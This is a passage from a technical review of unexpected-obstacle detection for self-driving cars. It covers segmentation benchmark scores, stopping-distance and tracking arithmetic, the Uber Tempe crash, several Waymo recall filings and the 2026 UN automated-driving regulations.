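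| Detector | FS Lost and Found (AP50) | RoadAnomaly21 (AP50) | RoadObstacle21 (AP50) | Average of all images (AP50 / AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 45.8 | 19.2 | 46.5 | 42.8 / 25.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 23.6 | 9.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 / 13.7 |
| U3HS | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.2 |

Mask2Anomaly scores 88.7 pixel AP and 9.0 object AP50 on the RoadAnomaly21 images. The two measures are too different to compare directly, but the gap shows that a high pixel score indicates little about how well a method separates objects. If a method marks a whole flock as one patch, its pixel score can be nearly perfect while its object score is zero.

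Scores fall further when a detector has to draw boxes instead of outlines. UGainS drops from 46.5 to 11.5 on RoadObstacle21. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute this to small errors at an object's edge, which affect a box more than an outline. Suppose an outline covers all of a 20 by 20 pixel object plus a strip one pixel high and 10 pixels long at its side. The outline's IoU is 400 / 410 = 0.98, but the box grows to 30 by 20 pixels and its IoU falls to 0.67.

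UGainS produced an average of 12.4 predictions per image, although the images contain only 2.2 objects on average, so at least ten predictions per image were false or duplicates on average. Nekrasov and colleagues set low confidence thresholds to collect many predictions. A car would use a higher threshold, which would reduce average recall below the 41% that UGainS reached with up to 100 boxes per image.

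### Errors by size, light and kind of object

Small objects are the weakest point in both benchmarks. ISSU divides anomalies into four groups, with limits at roughly 16 by 16, 48 by 48 and 112 by 112 pixels, and ignores anything below 7 by 7. These are the component F1 scores on still images after training on Indian images:

| Size group | PixOOD | RbA | EAM | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 22.4 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 28.5 |
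| Small | 43.6 | 32.7 | 39.7 | 51.1 |
| Large | 51.2 | 71.4 | 73.7 | 77.8 |
| Very large | 20.3 | 69.9 | 68.2 | 68.3 |

(RbA, EAM and UNO trained with stand-in anomalies. The scores are mostly higher than the overall F1, presumably because each group includes only part of the false alarms.)

Region-based detectors do well once an object covers a few thousand pixels. PixOOD beats RbA on the two smallest size groups but falls behind on large objects, where it tends to segment only part of the object. On images from the dashcam, UNO's score for very large objects drops from 68.3 to 41.9 and PixOOD's from 20.3 to 9.1, while UNO's scores for the two smallest groups hardly get worse. Blur or noise apparently makes it harder to segment a whole object, even a nearby one.

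In OoDIS, UGainS reaches an AP50 of 19.9 on objects below 1,000 pixels, and Mask2Anomaly reaches 2.7. A box 50 cm wide and high covers about 1,000 pixels at 36 metres in the *Lost and Found* camera, so beyond that distance it would fall in the size group that both detectors mostly miss. Between 1,000 and 10,000 pixels, both exceed 50. Above 10,000 pixels, Mask2Anomaly scores 48.3. UGainS scores only 31.7, possibly because a point on a large animal or vehicle leads SAM to outline only part of it.

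Low light, which in ISSU includes night, dawn, fog and rain, affects the hardest pixels most. On still images, RbA's AP falls only from 79.6 to 75.4, but its FPR95 rises from 3.4% to 74.4% and its component F1 drops from 22.1 to 12.3. RbA still gives most anomalous pixels high scores but barely detects a minority of them. PixOOD loses much more AP, from 34.2 to 5.6. The still test set has only 132 low-light images, so a few objects could shift these figures considerably. The published low-light scores for UNO and EAM on these images are identical in all three measures, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

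Location affects a detector's results because the country may be unfamiliar and because the detector can raise false alarms outside the road. For RbA trained on Cityscapes and tested on still images, scoring only the road raises AP from 56.4 to 76.1. But FPR95 on the road is 68.9%, which indicates that RbA still scores some objects there as normal.

There is less evidence on how performance varies by kind of object, because Laskar, Nekrasov and their colleagues break down their results by size but not by kind. The clearest finding is that the animals in a group are hard to separate. Separate scores for debris, animals and vehicles would help engineers more than a more precise AP score, because cars encounter debris and deer on different roads and at different distances.

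### BRAVO: pretraining against architecture

The BRAVO challenge of 2024 tested how segmentation networks cope with bad weather, image damage and unknown objects together. It attracted nearly 100 submissions (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*). Teams could train only on Cityscapes in one track, while the other also allowed six further driving datasets.

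The BRAVO test images came from real scenes in fog, night, rain and snow, from SegmentMeIfYouCan, and from Cityscapes images to which the organisers had added raindrops, light flares, unknown objects or new backgrounds. The ranking combined two scores, one for accuracy and the reliability of the network's confidence on known classes, and one for the detection of unknown objects. The BRAVO index is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. The winning entry scored 69.8 on the first and 88.1 on the second, giving an index of 77.9.

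The winners, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, took DINOv2, added a single linear layer that turns features into class scores, and fine-tuned the whole network on Cityscapes. They used no special anomaly score, only each pixel's highest class score. Their experiments changed one part at a time, from the pretraining to the size of the network and the decoder, the part that produces the labels:

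| Pretraining | Network size | Decoder | Unknown objects (AP / FPR95) | Overlap on known classes | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | small | linear | 30.0 / 38.6% | 44.9% | 54.1 |
| DINOv2 | small | linear | 58.9 / 20.2% | 66.5% | 69.9 |
| DINOv2 | base | linear | 70.6 / 15.1% | 71.7% | 75.5 |
| DINOv2 | large | linear | 76.7 / 15.0% | 75.9% | 77.2 |
| DINOv2 | giant | linear | 74.3 / 15.3% | 77.6% | 76.1 |
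| DINOv2 | giant | Mask2Former | 84.1 / 4.5% | 78.2% | 64.5 |

Better pretraining alone nearly doubled AP on unknown objects. Larger networks also did better, except that the largest did slightly worse than the second largest. The winning entry used the large network with image patches of 8 by 8 pixels instead of 16 by 16, which raised AP to 81.7.

Vu and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining mattered more than elaborate network design, and they call it surprising that a linear decoder beat more sophisticated ones. The linear decoder did score higher on the index, but the Mask2Former decoder was better at finding unknown objects, with 10 points more AP and an FPR95 more than two thirds lower. It ranked lower because its confidence did not reliably indicate its mistakes on known classes. An engineer who needs a debris alarm might reasonably choose the Mask2Former entry despite its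 lower index.

Training on several datasets did not help either. The best index in that track was 62.6, compared with 77.9 for training on Cityscapes alone. This is weak evidence against using more data, because the two tracks had different teams using different base networks. It also does not contradict the gain from local training images reported in ISSU.

### Better backbones or better anomaly scores

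The BRAVO experiments and the tests on Mask2Former suggest that most of the rise in AP comes from the network rather than the formula for the anomaly score. With the same small network size and simple score, DINOv2 pretraining added 29 points. For RbA on RoadAnomaly, using a different backbone changed AP by 40 points, while using a different score on a fixed network changed it by about one.

Methods that differ moderately in AP can differ greatly in FPR95. In ISSU, Laskar and colleagues applied the RbA and PEBAL scores to a network with the same architecture and the same overlap on known classes, trained without stand-in anomalies. On still images, RbA had the higher AP (75.7 against 69.9) but a much worse FPR95 (73.4% against 9.2%). Training RbA with stand-in anomalies cut its FPR95 to 3.9% and raised its AP by only 3.4 points. The choice of score and training therefore mainly affects the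 minority of objects that look most like known classes, which are also the ones a car is most likely to hit.

A strong backbone is not enough either. PixOOD uses DINOv2 features but has the lowest whole-image AP of the three detectors in every ISSU test above. Kerssies and colleagues leave open whether specialised anomaly scores still add anything to networks like theirs. Answering that would require running the leading anomaly scores on the same DINOv2 network, testing them on several benchmarks, and reporting the number of separate objects found alongside AP.

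### What hidden labels protect against

SegmentMeIfYouCan keeps the test labels of RoadAnomaly21 private, but 32 of the 100 images came from RoadAnomaly, whose labels anyone can download. Mu and colleagues, for example, compared the components of LARAD on RoadAnomaly. This is normal practice, but some of the images they used also count in the private test.

The small number of images also makes the top of the table unstable. Anomalies cover 13.8% of the pixels, which is equivalent to about 14 full images out of the 100. If all images had the same size, a single animal covering 35% of its image would account for 2.5% of all anomalous pixels. Missing it completely could lower AP by about 2.5 points, ten times LARAD's lead over UNO. Two such animals would make up the entire 5% of anomalous pixels that a method can miss at the FPR95 threshold, so missing both could raise FPR95 from 2% to a far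 higher value.

Repeated submissions add a small bias, because a team that publishes the best of several submitted versions is partly selecting for luck, even though it never sees the test labels. Larger test sets would reduce this bias. OoDIS, which also keeps its test labels private, has 787 images.

A benchmark can't expose weaknesses that its images don't test, even if its labels are private. Laskar and colleagues tested detectors that were among the top performers on SegmentMeIfYouCan. When trained on Cityscapes and scored over the whole image, every region-based detector among them had an FPR95 of at least 64% on ISSU's still images.

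## From a detected region to a braking decision

Before a car brakes or steers, its software has to apply a threshold to the anomaly scores, group the flagged pixels into an object, estimate the object's distance, track it over several images and judge whether it is dangerous. Each step takes time and can add an error, and the software has to finish them all while the car still has room to stop.

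### Stopping distance and object size

A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, where $t$ is the delay between the moment the camera records the object and the moment the brakes take hold, and $a$ is the deceleration. The figures below assume a delay of 0.5 seconds, firm braking at 6 m/s², a straight and level road, and an object that stays where it is. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the car rolls 18 metres during the delay and needs another 109 metres to brake, 127 metres in all.

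An object of height $H$ at distance $d$ is $fH/d$ pixels high in the image, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The table shows the results for a box 30 cm wide and high and the *Lost and Found* camera, which has a focal length of 2300 pixels. The last column gives the gap between neighbouring beams of the 128-beam LiDAR in the STU dataset.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Height of the box | Area of the box | Gap between laser beams |
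|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 30 pixels | 900 pixels | 14 cm |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | 13 pixels | 174 pixels | 32 cm |
| 100 km/h | 78 m | 9 pixels | 78 pixels | 48 cm |
| 130 km/h | 127 m | 5 pixels | 30 pixels | 78 cm |

At motorway speed, the box covers about 30 pixels when the car has to start reacting. The default procedure for RoadObstacle21 deletes predictions below 50 pixels, a size the box reaches at 98 metres. With that filter, a car could stop in time only from speeds up to about 113 km/h, however good its detector is. At 130 km/h it would still hit the box at about 67 km/h. The filter was set for the benchmark's images, so the distance would differ with another camera.

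Other tests do not cover these distances either. ISSU, the Indian benchmark, excludes anomalies smaller than 7 by 7 pixels, so it leaves out the box at 127 metres. The LiDAR evaluation by Nekrasov and colleagues ends at 50 metres, and a detector limited to that range supports speeds up to about 78 km/h. At 127 metres, the laser beams are so far apart that they would miss the box in more than half of all scans.

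These distances are sensitive to the assumptions. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 181 metres to stop from 130 km/h, and at that distance the box is less than 4 pixels high. Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 3.6 metres, and some of the detectors timed earlier would use up most of the half-second by themselves. Doubling the focal length quadruples the area of the box to about 120 pixels, but it narrows the view from about 48° to 25°, so the car needs a second camera for everything else.

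### Threshold, grouping and distance

A single threshold, fixed before the car is driven, has to be low enough to catch a faint object early and high enough to justify hard braking. Software can instead use two thresholds, tracking a region once its score passes the low one and braking hard only when it passes the high one.

Grouping can fail by splitting an obstacle or merging it with another object. If it splits a ladder into small patches, each may fall below the minimum size. If it merges a tyre with the parked car behind it, the software may place the tyre at the car's distance and react too late. The stereo detector of *Lost and Found* searches for neighbouring points along the camera's line of sight, because distance errors spread an object's measured points in that direction.

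A single camera gives no direct distance. Software can estimate it from the row where the object touches the road, assuming that the road is flat:

$$d = \frac{f\,h}{r}$$

Here $h$ is the height of the camera and $r$ is the number of rows between the horizon and the object's lower edge. For a camera 1.3 metres above the road, an object 127 metres away touches the road about 24 rows below the horizon. If the car's nose dips or rises by a tenth of a degree, the object moves by 4 rows in the image and the estimate changes to 109 or 153 metres. The shorter estimate could make the car brake harder than necessary, and the longer one could lead to a collision.

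Two cameras 21 cm apart estimate distance more accurately. At 127 metres the disparity is 3.8 pixels, and an error of a quarter of a pixel shifts the estimated distance by about 8 metres. LiDAR is far more accurate if a beam hits the object.

### False alarms per minute and tracking

Benchmarks count errors per image, which must be converted to a rate per minute to show what a passenger would experience. On the 327 images of RoadObstacle21, the entropy maximization detector that Chan and colleagues tested produced 158 false components at an overlap threshold of 0.5, or about 290 false alarms per minute at ten images per second. Without the 50-pixel filter, which a car would have to drop to detect the box at 127 metres, the detector produced 758 false components, or about 1,390 per minute.

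These rates come from images that researchers chose because they contain obstacles on difficult surfaces, so ordinary driving could produce far fewer false alarms. The rates also count only false alarms on the road. Even a hundredth of 290 would be about three false alarms a minute, which is too many for a car to brake each time this detector finds an obstacle in a single image.

Tracking reduces the number of false alarms. The software predicts where a detected object should appear in the next image, given the car's own movement, and confirms the object only if it is repeatedly detected where predicted. A common rule requires a detection in at least $k$ of the last $n$ images. The table shows how well such rules work if the errors in different images are independent. It uses the 54% detection rate that entropy maximization achieved on single images and an invented 1% chance that a given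 harmless patch of road triggers a false alarm.

| Rule | Real object confirmed | Harmless patch confirmed | Time the images span | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 image | 54% | 1% | – | – |
| 3 of 5 images | 58% | 0.001% | 0.4 s | 14 m |
| 3 of 10 images | 97% | 0.011% | 0.9 s | 33 m |

The longer rule finds nearly every object and still removes almost all false alarms, but it can add 33 metres to the stopping distance. A car that waits for ten images at 130 km/h would have to detect the box at up to 160 metres.

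In practice, errors are correlated between images. A manhole cover that looks odd in one image looks odd in the next, and a tyre that resembles asphalt keeps resembling it. If a fifth of the 290 false alarms per minute come from such lasting features, each visible for three seconds, or 30 images, those 58 detections belong to about two features. Tracking could then reduce the false alarms to about two per minute, but not below that, because it would confirm both features as objects. Only a better detector, another sensor or a judgement that the object is harmless could remove those two.

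AP, FPR95 and component F1 score images separately, so two detectors with equal scores can behave very differently after tracking. One may raise brief, scattered false alarms that tracking removes, while the other may react to every repaired patch of asphalt for as long as it is in view. Measuring this difference requires long, labelled recordings of ordinary roads.

### Braking for a paper bag

A paper bag and a block of concrete can both be correctly detected as road obstacles, but braking hard for the bag is a mistake if another car follows closely. Suppose both cars travel at 130 km/h, one second (36 metres) apart, and the front car brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 32 km/h. If that driver reacts in less than a second, the cars do not collide.

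A simple rule weighs the two errors. If $p$ is the probability that the object is dangerous, braking is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{brake}}}{C_{\text{hit}}}$$

where $C_{\text{brake}}$ is the expected harm from braking and $C_{\text{hit}}$ is the expected harm from hitting a dangerous object. With an empty road behind, hitting the object might be 50 times as harmful as braking, so a probability above 2% is enough. With a lorry close behind, the ratio might be 2, and the car should brake hard only above 50%. (Both ratios are invented.) The right threshold for the same object therefore depends on traffic, which an anomaly score does not take into account.

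A car can postpone the decision by braking gently. If a car at 130 km/h slows at 2 m/s² for one second while it collects more images, and then has to brake fully, it stops about 13 metres earlier than if it had kept its speed during that second. The slowdown also gives a following driver much more time to react.

At long range, it is hard to judge how dangerous an object is. At 127 metres, one pixel of the *Lost and Found* camera covers 5.5 cm, so a plank 10 cm high, which many cars could pass over, appears about two pixels shorter than a block 20 cm high, which could damage them. Neither a camera nor a laser measures weight, so software has to infer it from what the object appears to be, and it has little basis for doing so when the object fits none of its classes.

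Steering around the object can take less distance than stopping. Moving 2 metres sideways with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² takes 1.6 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 77 metres during the delay and this manoeuvre, compared with 127 metres for the delay and braking. Below about 70 km/h, braking needs less distance. Steering also requires a free lane beside the car, and many of the deaths linked to debris followed an attempt to avoid it.

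### What recalls and investigations show

In the US, manufacturers must report any safety defects they find to NHTSA, and the reports are public. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several involving objects or surfaces its cars should have avoided. The table sorts these and other documented cases by the step that failed.

| Case | Detected? | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
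| Pedestrian with a bicycle, Tempe, 2018 | Yes, 5.6 s before impact | Changing classification, delayed braking | Pedestrian killed |
| Gates and chains, 2022–2024 | Not stated | Detection or response | 16 collisions, no injuries |
| Utility pole, Phoenix, 2024 | Yes | Object judged unlikely to cause damage | Car damaged |
| Child, Santa Monica, 2026 | Yes, at once according to Waymo | Too close to stop | Minor injuries |
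| Flooded road, San Antonio, 2026 | Yes | Car slowed but drove on | Empty car swept away |
| Freeway construction zones, 2026 | In part | Zone not recognised, or wrong priority | Cars drove into closed lanes |
| Pothole, Dallas, 2026 | Not stated | Unknown | One rider reported seeking medical care |

#### Tempe: detected for 5.6 seconds and never understood

The best-documented case is the collision on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road at night. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

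The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. Smart Cities Dive contradicts the finding about classification, reporting that the car's label for her changed several times and listing "pedestrian" among the labels.

According to the full NTSB report, the software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. As a result, it treated a woman who had been moving across the road for seconds as a new object with no history each time it reclassified her. The software also had a class called "other" for unknown objects, which it treated as stationary and ignored unless they were directly in the car's path.

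Uber's system therefore had a label for things outside the known classes, which is what an anomaly detector is meant to provide, but the label made the car less cautious. Detecting that an object is unknown helps only if the planning software responds by continuing to track the object and leaving room for it.

Braking also came too late. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the danger, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms. According to Rappler, the system detected an imminent collision about 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed extreme braking and steering.

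Uber limited its test cars to 45 mph (72 km/h). At that speed, a car travels 113 metres in 5.6 seconds and, by the formula above, needs 44 metres to stop. With 1.2 seconds' warning, it would have had only 24 metres left and would have covered 20 of them during the one-second pause. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that its revised software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is the company's account of a simulated outcome, but it is consistent with the arithmetic, since a car at 45 mph covers 80 metres in 4 seconds, more than the 44 it needs to stop.

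The safety driver, who was meant to take over, was looking away from the road. Uber's test mode also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance system, so no second system could brake.

#### Gates, chains and a utility pole

Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars in May 2025 because some had collided with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024 that the agency cited when it opened an investigation. It also lists nine that Waymo supplied, the last in December 2024. Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, but entered only "not reported" in the field for the cause. The report therefore does not establish whether these were missed detections.

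A detector could plausibly miss a chain. At 23 metres, the stopping distance from 50 km/h, a chain 2 cm thick is two pixels high in the *Lost and Found* camera, and it can hang between two laser beams 14 cm apart. Waymo uses different sensors, so these figures show only why such barriers are hard to detect in general. Waymo installed the improved software between November and December 2024, months before it filed the recall, and reported that it "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

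The cause is clearer in the recall of 672 cars a year earlier. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four conditions had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
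- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby made the car keep its distance.

The damage score is a judgement of danger, like the one needed for the paper bag. In this case the score was too low, an error that can lead to a collision, even though every street dataset labels this kind of object. Waymo changed the software and the map so that a second source of information could correct a wrong score.

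#### Floods, construction zones and a child

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car approached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars. When it was filed, Waymo had only an interim remedy, which keeps cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that a creek in San Antonio swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo car had to be rescued from high water in the city on 4 April.

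The benchmarks treat anomalies as objects with boundaries, so they don't cover flood water. Flood water is also flat, so a detector that looks for upright shapes would not flag it. In San Antonio, however, the system detected the water but did not respond correctly.

Freeway construction zones caused a larger group of errors. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in six events. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

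An obstacle detector that marks each cone perfectly would not have prevented this. The cars avoided the cones by driving between them, but the meaning of a row of cones depends on how they are arranged.

Waymo updated its cars by 29 June, but the problem continued. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the US, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes before it had finished a remedy. A separate recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. The same kind of tracking error could affect small debris, which can disappear behind the car in front.

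Distance was the limiting factor when a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the collision. With the assumptions above, a car needs about 8.6 metres to stop from 17 mph, so the child probably appeared closer than that. Waymo also says that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA is examining whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school at that time of day, which obstacle detection alone cannot determine.

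*A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident registry, quotes a crash report to NHTSA about a Tesla that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph in Dallas in September 2026. Whether the car detected the pothole is unknown.

#### How far the records can be trusted

Most of the cases with a stated cause are failures of judgement or response, not of detection. This does not prove that detection is nearly solved, because a company can describe a wrong response from its logs, while an object that the software never registered leaves little trace unless the car hits it. None of the Waymo filings concerns a tyre, a mattress or a deer, and a collision with small debris may go unreported if it causes no damage.

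The filings also omit the distances driven, so nobody can calculate collisions per kilometre from them. Waymo wrote them and chose how precisely to describe each cause. The Tempe investigation is stronger evidence because an independent agency reconstructed, second by second, what the software had recorded.

### LiDAR, radar and occupancy prediction

Developers supplement camera labels with data from other sensors. According to the NTSB, Uber's test car had a LiDAR with a range of more than 100 metres, eight radars, and eleven cameras, two of them with a narrow view for long-range stereo vision. The radars could scan up to 180 metres ahead in a 20° field or up to 65 metres in a 90° field. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* describes radars around Waymo's fifth-generation cars and two camera systems on the roof.

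Each sensor can catch an object that has no label, but by different means:

- LiDAR returns points from any solid surface, whether or not a network has a class for it, but few or none from a small object at long range.
- Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in darkness and fog. It has trouble separating a stationary object from the road, signs and bridges, which all approach the car at the same speed. Wood and plastic also reflect radar weakly.
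- Occupancy prediction uses a network to estimate which small blocks of space around the car are filled, without naming what fills them. The planner can then avoid a filled block whether it contains a sofa or a car.

Occupancy prediction estimates whether anything is there rather than which class it belongs to, which is close to the definition of a road obstacle. The network still needs examples, because it learns from recorded scenes and can mistake an unfamiliar flat object for road. Block size also matters. For example, a plank 5 cm high fills only an eighth of the height of a 40 cm block.

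Combining sensors helps most when their errors differ. If a camera misses 10% of obstacles and a LiDAR misses 20%, a car that reacts to either sensor misses 2% if the misses are independent, but it also reacts to the false alarms of both. A car that reacts only when both sensors detect an obstacle has far fewer false alarms but misses 28%. Small, flat, distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect, so together they probably miss more than 2%.

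There is little public evidence of how well these combinations work. The recall filings contain no detection rates by size, distance or kind of object, and the academic benchmarks do not test the companies' systems. The Straits Times reports Waymo's claim that its cars outperform comparable human drivers and cause far fewer crashes with injuries. Even if that is right, the comparison covers the whole system in ordinary traffic, where debris is rare, so it is weak evidence of how the system handles a mattress on the road at night.

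Uber's car also shows that more sensors do not guarantee a better decision. All its sensor types fed one classification process, but the software favored some sensors over others, depending partly on how recent an observation was, and this affected the label. The problem was how the software combined the sensor data and what it did with the result.

### ISO 21448 and the UN rules of 2026

Ordinary safety standards for car electronics deal with faults, such as a broken sensor, but a network can label a tyre as road without any such fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022 and known as "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that arises because a function is not good enough for the situation, as well as harm from foreseeable misuse.

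ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is low enough. An unexpected obstacle can belong to either group. A team can list "tyre on a motorway at night" as a scenario and test it, but can only hope that testing turns up an object nobody thought of. The standard prescribes no minimum object size or detection rate, so each developer must set and justify its own targets.

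On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully automated driving. They set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

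The forum adopted a UN Regulation, numbered 185 in GlobalAutoRegs' records, and a parallel global technical regulation. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-road tests. Manufacturers must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, and must monitor and report on it after deployment.

The entire driving task includes detecting and responding to objects, so a car that cannot handle debris would fail the general requirement. The summary gives no minimum object size, distance or permitted rate of false braking. An assessor must therefore judge whether a manufacturer's own targets are strict enough, for example whether a car allowed to drive at 130 km/h can detect a 30 cm object at 127 metres.

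Track tests and road tests each supply only part of the evidence. Obstacles are rare on real roads, but engineers can place thousands on a test track. If an event never occurs in n trials, a rule of thumb puts its rate below about 3/n. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, with varied objects, light and road surfaces. Testing for false braking requires long drives on ordinary roads without obstacles. Showing fewer than one false emergency stop per 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours of driving without one.

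The international motoring federation (FIA) welcomed the rules, but in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, advocacy director Stefano Ammirati calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology. For unexpected objects, the most important rule may be the requirement to monitor cars after deployment, because it could produce records of near misses and unnecessary braking that recall filings leave out.
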